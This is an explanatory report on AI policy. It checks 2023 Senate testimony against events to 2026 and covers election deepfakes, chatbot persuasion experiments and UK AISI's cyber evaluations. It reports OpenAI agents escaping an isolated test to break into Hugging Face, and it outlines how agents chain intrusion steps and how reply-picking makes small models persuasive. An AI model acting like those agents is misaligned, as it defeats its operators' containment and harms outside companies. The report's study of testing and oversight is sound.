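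Russell described an encrypted store of everything a model produces, which a platform could use to check whether a suspicious text came from a machine. Bengio wanted social media companies to open accounts only for people who had proved their identity, ideally in person, and said that "counterfeiting humans" should carry penalties at least as heavy as counterfeiting money. Amodei noted that scams with cloned voices were already illegal and supported stronger protections.

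Almost none of these measures involve testing a model before release. They regulate the person who makes the fake, the platform that carries it, or what the viewer sees, and Congress could pass them without deciding anything about frontier models. Bengio's limit on releasing large models is the exception, because it would keep a model from both trolls and bioterrorists. It also has a serious drawback, because it would restrict open-source releases. Bengio himself called open-source software "great for scientific progress" and said he had supported it for his whole career. The witnesses therefore proposed separate rules for elections, even though the hearing is remembered for a single testing regime.

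### How the testing regime would work

Amodei compared new AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if someone designs or uses them badly. His written testimony and his answers to the senators describe a regime with the following parts:

1. Developers test a powerful model at regular checkpoints during training, so that they can deal with a dangerous ability before training goes too far.
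2. The finished model has to pass a set of safety tests before the public or any customer can use it. Outside parties and the government's national security experts run some of these tests.
3. Testers give priority to national security, which means misuse of biology, computer systems or radiological material.
4. The tests "could also cover" misinformation, bias, privacy, child safety and copyright.
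5. They could also measure whether an autonomous system is able to escape control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was already trying to develop tests of this kind.
6. If a model passes and later turns out to be dangerous, there is a way to recall or modify it.

The White House commitments already covered some of this testing, but Amodei wanted a law that applied to every company and kept a model off the market until it met the standard.

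Amodei said that national security tests *should* come first and that the others *could* follow. If Congress wrote this into a statute, a developer with few testers might complete the biology tests every time and never run the child safety tests.

When Senator Josh Hawley asked for one or two things Congress should do immediately, Amodei returned to this proposal. He called testing a "scaffolding" for many concerns, because officials who start by testing for one thing can later test for many others.

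As with red teaming, the same staff and legal powers can serve for several dangers, but the argument for a single regime is less convincing for the tests themselves. Biosecurity experts can agree, at least roughly, that a model shouldn't supply the missing steps for a weapon. But any model that writes good English can write a false story about a candidate, so it is unclear what passing a misinformation test would mean. Amodei said that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, including some against producing misinformation or political bias, and stressed that the method was imperfect. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Russell and Blumenthal both said they didn't want a "Ministry of Truth", and a government that set the pass mark for a misinformation test would have to be very careful not to become one.

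### Nearer risks as practice for distant ones

Amodei thought that long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly. He wrote that it might be best to deal first with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". On this view, a government that tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons will learn how to set up tests, judge the results and stop a release before it has to test for loss of control.

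That is a practical reason to start with the medium term, and even someone who doubts that machines will ever escape control could accept it. But it depends on biological misuse becoming a problem before loss of control does. Otherwise, nobody will have had much practice by the time they have to deal with loss of control.

Amodei warned that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", far behind that of cars and aeroplanes. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and the wide release created the risk. Regulation would be a "rubber stamp", he said, if officials couldn't measure the danger. He wanted more money for research on measurement and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the tests.

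Blumenthal recalled hearing that another company had used graduate students for the kind of biological testing that Anthropic had given to leading experts, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he thought it more important that officials could replace a test once they learned that it didn't work. He expected officials to need that power because testers would probably, at least once and perhaps repeatedly, approve a model that turned out to be unsafe.

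Near the end of the hearing, Bengio said that Congress needed an agency because it couldn't write every necessary protection into a law when nobody knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also preferred one agency to ten, partly so that the United States could speak to other countries with a single voice. Amodei had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones more powers, as long as it happened fast.

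Russell relied less on testing. He hoped researchers would eventually build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, just as nuclear engineers had tightened their standard from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. Until then, he wanted a list of forbidden behaviours. If a system defamed a real person or helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, the government would remove it from the market until its developer could show it would never do so again. He also wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

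Russell's list puts present and future harms under one rule. But a recall comes after the first violation, which would be too late if that violation started a pandemic. Russell also supported third-party testing and licensing, so he presumably saw recalls as a supplement.

### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Amodei's company stood to gain from some of his proposals. Anthropic already tested its models for biological risks, so a legal duty to test would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival starting from nothing. He also warned that the release of ever larger open models was on "a very dangerous path", and Meta, a competitor, was releasing such models. When Hawley asked who owned Anthropic, Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor and said that press reports of $300 million for a stake of at least 10% sounded "broadly correct". This fits Tim Wu's suspicion about why large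 companies favour strict rules.

Other parts of the testimony went against Anthropic's interest. Amodei wrote that rigorous standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. A company that sells AI models would normally lose money from a slowdown, unless its rivals lost more. The two professors on the panel, who weren't running AI companies, also wanted outside testing and licences for developers. Anthropic's interest is therefore a better reason to distrust its private biology study than to reject testing.

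Blumenthal also worried that companies would capture any agency set up to regulate them. He therefore proposed letting individuals sue AI companies directly, and the witnesses nodded.

### The three periods checked against events to late 2026

Amodei's medium term ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so it is now possible to check his forecasts.

Developers started to take precautions against biological risks roughly when he said they would need to. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI did something similar with its ChatGPT agent that July, though neither company claimed to have proved the danger.

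The best direct test, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, found no such help for beginners. Novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, and 5.2% of those who could use AI completed the whole series, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the small gap does not show that AI held anyone back, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is still much better evidence on Amodei's forecast than the MIT exercise, because it measured what people could do with the advice. The trial used models from mid-2025, the very start of his medium term, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

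Anthropic's more recent findings are more worrying, but they concern well-resourced groups rather than beginners. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The increased danger from well-resourced groups is serious, but it doesn't confirm Amodei's 2023 prediction that AI would widen the range of people who could carry out an attack. That prediction remains unproven. It will also be hard to refute, because it applied only if developers added no safeguards, and they have added some.

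In cyberattacks, another of his medium-term fields, models improved quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests show.

Amodei's written testimony gave no date for long-term risks. At the hearing he said that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Blumenthal asked him about AutoGPT, a program that turned an ordinary chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet. Amodei said that such systems were "not particularly effective" yet but might be an early example of what was coming. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before.

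The agents acted outside the limits their operators had set, which is the kind of problem Amodei had placed in his last period. This happened almost exactly three years after the hearing, so his forecast for autonomy was about right, or slightly too cautious. This case also mixes two of his categories, because he had listed cyberattacks as a way people might misuse AI, and here the agents attacked a company although nobody had set out to misuse them. The incident was nowhere near a threat to humanity, and it doesn't show that people would permanently lose control of a more capable system.

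The short-term, medium-term and long-term risks did not arrive in order. Misinformation, the short-term risk, is still a concern a few weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. A mild form of the long-term risk has appeared, while the biological part of the medium-term risk remains in doubt. Amodei's plan to practise on nearer risks assumed a longer gap between them and the later ones than there was. He had told the senators to aim to have restraints against biological risks in place by 2025 or 2026, but by October 2026 Congress had still not made the tests he proposed compulsory.

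The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which raises a further difficulty for a testing law. Amodei proposed testing as the way to find a danger before it could reach anyone outside the company. His testimony also called for strict cybersecurity at AI companies, but to stop outsiders from stealing the models. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities would also have to set rules for containing the systems during the test. Of all the proposals at the hearing, Russell's kill switch for systems that break into other computers best fits what happened.

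## Deepfakes and AI persuasion in elections

At the Senate hearing, Amodei classed misinformation as a short-term risk, and Bengio called disinformation a growing risk. Both descriptions can now be checked against the several rounds of elections held since then.

### Two fake voices

Two months after the hearing, an audio clip began to spread on Facebook, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the conversation had never happened, and fact-checkers found signs that the clip was made with AI. It was hard to rebut because it came out during the legal moratorium before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stop campaigning. At the time, Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered video but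 not audio.

Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points, and the clip became the standard example of a deepfake that may have swung an election. The evidence that it did is weak. The last polls had shown a close race, polls often miss by a few points, and nobody measured how many people changed their vote because of the clip.

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Biden still won the primary. Investigators traced the call to a political consultant, who said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined him $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the commission banned AI-generated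 voices in robocalls within days of the call. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, many of which require disclaimers on synthetic media close to an election.

Both fakes were audio only, which is cheaper to make than convincing video, and both appeared too close to the vote for a slow correction to help. The American authorities could respond more easily because the call went through a telephone network that a regulator already supervised.

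### The 2024 elections

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that deepfakes of politicians could be "an atomic bomb". An opinion piece for the American news channel MS NOW later collected observers' findings from several elections. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded monitoring network, identified no major disinformation incident and no flood of deepfakes. The British fact-checkers Full Fact said that no deepfake had dominated even one day of the United Kingdom's campaign. Deepfakes were widespread in India, but researchers saw little impact, and observers in Pakistan and Indonesia reported minimal disinformation.

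The piece argued against California's new election laws and appeared before the American vote, so it is a somewhat selective source. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also concluded that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI in national elections. It argued that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, that audiences already have far more to read and watch than time allows, and that people's votes depend on their income, culture and personal history.

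Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, gave a different explanation in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025): campaigns had mostly held back because staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who used deepfakes. The few who experimented openly did not do well. The Social Science Research Council, which drew on 20 interviews with consultants, AI vendors and others, mentions Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate who used a fully synthetic caller. Daniels received plenty of press coverage but lost her election.

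These two explanations lead to different forecasts. If persuasion is hard, better tools won't change much, but if campaigns were holding back out of fear, they will use deepfakes once the fear fades. Harper thought it was already fading by late 2025, citing AI videos that the White House and Donald Trump had posted to mock opponents.

### What researchers counted in the 2026 midterms

Harper was right about use. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, kept a running count of ads made or altered with AI. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and had student coders flag suspicious images.

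| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | not reported |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| Last weekend before 3 November | close to 300 | over $187 million | not reported |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the third from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), and the last from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. For the whole 2024 cycle, the Wesleyan Media Project found about $50,000 of such spending. Republican candidates and groups sponsored roughly 80% of the ads in the September and October counts. By the end, more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's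 *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

It is fairly clear that spending on these ads rose, but the size of the increase, more than 3,000 times in two years, is uncertain. The $187 million is what sponsors paid to show the ads, and it includes the full amount for an ad even if AI only improved a background. Researchers also had more reason to look for AI in 2026 than in 2024. However, the project calls its total an undercount, because no federal law requires a disclaimer and subtle uses of AI can easily escape notice.

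The ads varied widely, and some could not have been mistaken for real footage. One of the cruder ones, from the Michigan Senate candidate Mike Rogers, showed his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, riding inside a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders and two other well-known left-wing politicians, all in Greek armour. Another, from the nonprofit Citizens for Sanity, showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, dressed as Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and singing about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* reports that this ad drew millions of views (Tuquero, 2026).

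Other ads were much closer to deception. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee made a realistic video of Talarico reading social media posts he had written years earlier, though he had never filmed himself reading them. The words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner, in lettering that was easy to miss (The Express Tribune, 2026). In September his opponent Ken Paxton published a lifelike clip of Talarico writing "let there be six genders" in a Bible with crayons, along with a code for donating to Paxton, according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*.

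Laws requiring disclaimers did not obviously work. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, compared the September ads with a list of state laws for Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Disclaimers appeared on 29% of the AI ads in states with a disclosure law and 32% in states without such a law. Ridout warned that some ads fell outside the laws because of how they used AI, and that some had aired before a law took effect. So the comparison doesn't show that campaigns ignored the rules, although New York Democrats filed a complaint accusing a Republican candidate for governor of doing so.

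### What the ads did to votes and to trust

The Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. El-Sayed beat Rogers and Talarico beat Paxton. CNA reports that efforts by Russia, Iran and others to sway voters appeared minimal overall, and that there was no sign that anyone hacked voting systems or altered counts. Nobody has found a clear effect of AI ads on the results.

That doesn't show the ads had no effect, because Paxton might have lost by more or by less without them. His earlier primary win over Senator John Cornyn doesn't show an effect either, since both sides used AI images and one of them had to win. Straight Arrow News' *The AI campaign season is here* describes an ad supporting Paxton that showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and a mailer from Cornyn's campaign that showed Paxton eating ice cream with another. To measure an effect, researchers would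 need to choose at random which voters saw an ad, or compare similar places that differed only in the ads they received.

Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that the AI ads failed because they were often absurd and that "true stories told by real people" work better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, thought AI ads were good for reinforcing a message and would be indistinguishable from ordinary ads by 2028. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the makers mostly wanted to excite online supporters and raise money. That would fit the donation code on Paxton's video and would make votes the wrong thing to measure. Cost is a simpler explanation. According to IBTimes UK, one ad maker said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film could now be generated for $200,000. These are informed opinions from people who run campaigns, some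 of whom also sell ads.

Several experts argued that the real damage was to trust. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that fakes let people dismiss genuine evidence as made up, and that election results can't show the slow loss of confidence in institutions that follows. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told The Straits Times that voters may come to doubt everything and tune out.

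The claim that deepfakes erode trust is plausible, and Saifuddin cited his own research on deepfakes in several countries. But the size of any loss of trust is unknown. In a survey about the midterms by a University of California, San Diego centre, reported by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Concern about deepfakes is not the same as lost trust in elections, and some of it may come from news coverage of deepfakes. Researchers could test the claim by asking the same people about their trust in institutions before and after a campaign, and comparing those who had seen many fakes with those who had seen few.

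### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can argue back, whereas a deepfake shows everyone the same thing. In December 2025, two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* measured how well chatbots persuade people this way.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), released in July and later published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points therefore means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10% of people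 changed sides.

The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an effect of almost 12 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Making many factual claims was the most persuasive tactic. Models told to give information and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which gives little support to Russell's warning at the Senate hearing about personalised campaigns. When GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science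 News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". His colleagues had tested this by telling one model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive.

The *Nature* study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for one candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and in national elections in Canada and Poland. A bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a bot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The American shifts were much smaller than those on policy issues, presumably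 because most Americans already had firm views on Trump and fewer had thought hard about any particular policy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments by a team at the UK AI Security Institute (the government's AI testing body) and the University of Oxford. The experiments compared AI with skilled people at persuading 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for ordinary members of the public, whose top bonus was £10. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

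| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but still lost by about four. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Much of its advantage seems to come from volume, as it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under those limits. True and false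 claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared. So the AI's advantage is real and a small part of it lasts, but a campaign would have to talk to people repeatedly or close to the vote. Nobody yet knows whether the effects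 of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Does persuasion grow with capability?

Whether AI grows more persuasive with every new model matters for the near-term and long-term labels, because a skill that keeps growing needs a different rule from one that has levelled off. The 2025 experiments are the best evidence. Across all models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Later training can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in training computation, which would add about 3.2 points on the same trend.

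A compute threshold would be a poor test of a model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Training Llama 3.1 8B had taken roughly a fiftieth of the computation estimated for GPT-4o. The second system raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could build very persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. However, the system that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could refuse a propagandist that service, but a determined group could presumably use a large open model instead.

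### From a laboratory effect to a vote

Rand told Scientific American that the December studies are evidence against the belief that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. Rand is right about people who are already in the conversation, but the studies didn't test the Knight Institute's other obstacle, getting people's attention in the first place, because the researchers paid participants to take part.

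Suppose a campaign in a state with four million voters gets 1% of them, or 40,000 people, into a serious political conversation with a chatbot. If the American shift of 3.9 points meant that 3.9% of those people changed their vote, which is a generous assumption, 1,560 people would switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 3,120 votes. If 40% of the effect lasted a month, roughly as in the *Science* study, about 1,250 votes would remain, or 0.03% of the total, which could decide only an extremely close race. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double that number, but reaching 30% of voters would multiply it by thirty.

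The known attempts to reach voters with fake accounts mostly failed at that first step. CNA describes three cases from around the midterms:

- Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found three groups of accounts linked to China on the platform X. Most of the attention they drew came from their own circles.
- Alethea, a threat intelligence firm, reported on Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. In early October it used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots, with more than 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French elections at once.
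- OpenAI found an Iranian-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025, mostly about relations between the two countries.

These reports cover only operations that somebody caught. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore pointed out that others may have gone unnoticed, and that targets have a reason to keep quiet. A bot that repeats a slogan 1,000 times also isn't holding a conversation, as the chatbots in the experiments did, and CNA doesn't say how many of the Russian accounts used AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. If those reports are right, the method is already in use outside experiments, but nobody has measured its effect there.

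The makers of popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people every week. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a company could tilt an election by deciding which positions its models will argue for. There is no evidence that any company has done this. So far, few voters seem to consult chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Other data it describes suggest that people mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote, and seldom ask whom to vote for. That could change within a couple of elections, as it did with social media.

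### Three cases on the four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions show how different these risks are. The table uses them to compare a crude deepfake (the Trojan horse ad), a realistic one (the Slovak audio or the Connolly video), and a mass persuasion campaign in which thousands of AI accounts talk with voters. The placements are judgements based on the evidence above.

| | Crude deepfake | Realistic deepfake | Mass persuasion campaign |
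|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Current systems, and easier with each new one | Current systems can argue well enough; reaching and holding voters at scale is unproven |
| Impacts | Within one campaign | Within hours, with a possible slow loss of trust | Over months or years of repeated contact |
| Certainty | Fairly high: it exists and has no visible effect on results | Mixed: it exists, its effect on votes is unmeasured | Mixed: strong in experiments, unknown in real elections |
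| Extremity | Low | Usually low, high if it changes a close result | Potentially high, if a few actors can steer public opinion |
| Most suitable tool | Labelling | Platform duties | Model evaluation, with platform duties |

"Near-term" describes the crude deepfake on every row, but it describes the persuasion campaign only in part. A lawmaker who relied on the label would expect the campaign's harm to show up in the next election result. If the effect built up over years, the lawmaker would see no harm in that result, conclude that the danger had passed, and drop the matter. "Long-term" would also be wrong, because the models that beat the debaters are already on sale. The realistic deepfake falls between the two, so Bengio's "growing" fits it better than Amodei's "short-term".

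Labelling suits sponsors who put their name on an ad. A campaign committee has an address and can be fined, so it has some reason to comply, though the disclaimer figures suggest that many don't. But labels are most reliable where viewers need them least. Hardly anyone believed the Trojan horse was real, while whoever made the Slovak audio was never going to label it. The effect of labels on people who read them is also unclear. Straight Arrow News cites a study in which disclosing AI made ads up to 31.5% less effective, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labels didn't make AI messages less persuasive. Both findings may be true, because people can decline to click on an ad and still accept an argument.

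When a realistic fake is anonymous, the platform is the only party a regulator can find in time. If platforms had to act quickly on an election authority's warning, the Connolly video might have stayed online for one or two hours instead of 12. European law already requires very large platforms to address risks to elections. A duty to act quickly does little against fakes in private messaging apps, and a platform that must decide in an hour will sometimes remove a genuine recording. The same duty covers part of a persuasion campaign, because platforms can also look for networks of fake accounts.

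Neither tool deals with the persuasive skill itself. Evaluation can, at least in principle, because the Oxford and AISI experiments are already a test of it. A government could run a new model through the same conversations before release, compare it with older models, and check how many of its claims are true. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models has a category for this kind of danger, called harmful manipulation. (California, by contrast, wrote separate laws for election deepfakes and for catastrophic risk.)

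Routine testing for persuasion would be difficult in practice. The four experiments took seven months and nearly 7,000 participants, and developers release models much faster than that, so a routine test would have to be smaller or use simulated voters, who may not respond as people do. A pass mark would also be hard to set, because the skill that moves voters also raises money for Save the Children, and a model that gives many accurate facts will be persuasive without doing anything wrong. A more useful test might measure how often a model makes false claims when someone tells it to persuade, and check whether it will agree to operate a thousand fake personas.

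## The UK AI Security Institute and how model evaluations work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the persuasion experiments, tests frontier models for the British government, often before companies release them. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded state-backed AI body in the world. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. At the Senate hearing, Amodei asked for a law requiring such tests. AISI already runs them without one, so its record shows what testing can achieve and how much it depends on companies' cooperation.

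### From a feared harm to a test

An evaluation replaces a harm that nobody wants to see with tasks that testers can watch a model attempt. AISI's tests follow roughly these steps:

1. The testers choose a harm, such as a cyberattack on a company or the making of a biological weapon.
2. They build tasks that stand for steps towards it. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to break into a small computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In biology, it answers exam questions, writes laboratory protocols and works out why an experiment has failed.
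3. They draw out the best performance they can get, with suitable tools, a generous amount of computing and some safeguards switched off.
4. They compare the result with a human baseline, meaning the score of skilled people on similar tasks, or with a threshold that somebody set in advance.
5. They repeat the tests on each new model. The AI Security Institute examined more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years.

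Testers switch off safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them. The amount of computing they allow also affects the result. Models work in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word, and a model allowed more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. A tester who stops early may conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed longer.

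Comparisons between models and human experts are easy to misread. People with doctorates or similar professional experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AISI reports that models have since far surpassed the biology experts, with chemistry not far behind. But answering questions is only a small part of making a weapon, and the randomised trial described earlier found no sign that AI helped novices in the laboratory.

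Even with a baseline, someone has to set a threshold for high scores and decide what happens when a model reaches it. In Britain the companies do this themselves in their safety frameworks, and AISI can't block the release of a model it considers dangerous.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

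The model starts with access to the network. It has to map the machines, exploit their weaknesses, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent program that gives the model Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and runs the model in a loop. The model reasons about what to do and issues a command, the program carries it out, and the model reads the output before choosing its next move. When the record of the attack gets too long, the program condenses it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

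The table gives the results from two AI Security Institute publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and its follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. "Cooling Tower" is a second simulated network, built around industrial control equipment.

| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
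|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 attempts | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version never finished, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

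The average number of steps completed is useful because it shows progress before a model can finish an attack. Suppose a model had the same, independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps. At 96.3% per step, it would finish 30% of its attempts, because 0.963^32 is about 0.30. At 98.4%, it would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again, but a small gain in reliability can still double the number of completed attacks. A regulator who counted only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero and missed that it was getting halfway through.

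The Last Ones is also an easy target because nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

It then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

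AISI called this result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believed the models could do more than the test showed. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. They can both be right, since AISI was describing the models' capabilities while Haigh was considering a real attack, where a security team might notice and respond. Haigh also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

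### From single results to a trend

Amodei based his 2023 forecast on what goes into a model, whereas AISI measures what the model can do. AISI reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks in early 2024, and that no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

AISI measures the pace of progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. It calculates this from short, self-contained tasks rather than the simulated networks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches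 H × 2^(t/d) after t months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow 8-fold to roughly two hours at the first rate, or about 34-fold to roughly nine hours at the second. A lawmaker setting tests in 2025 for review two years later would have planned very differently depending on which estimate was right. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

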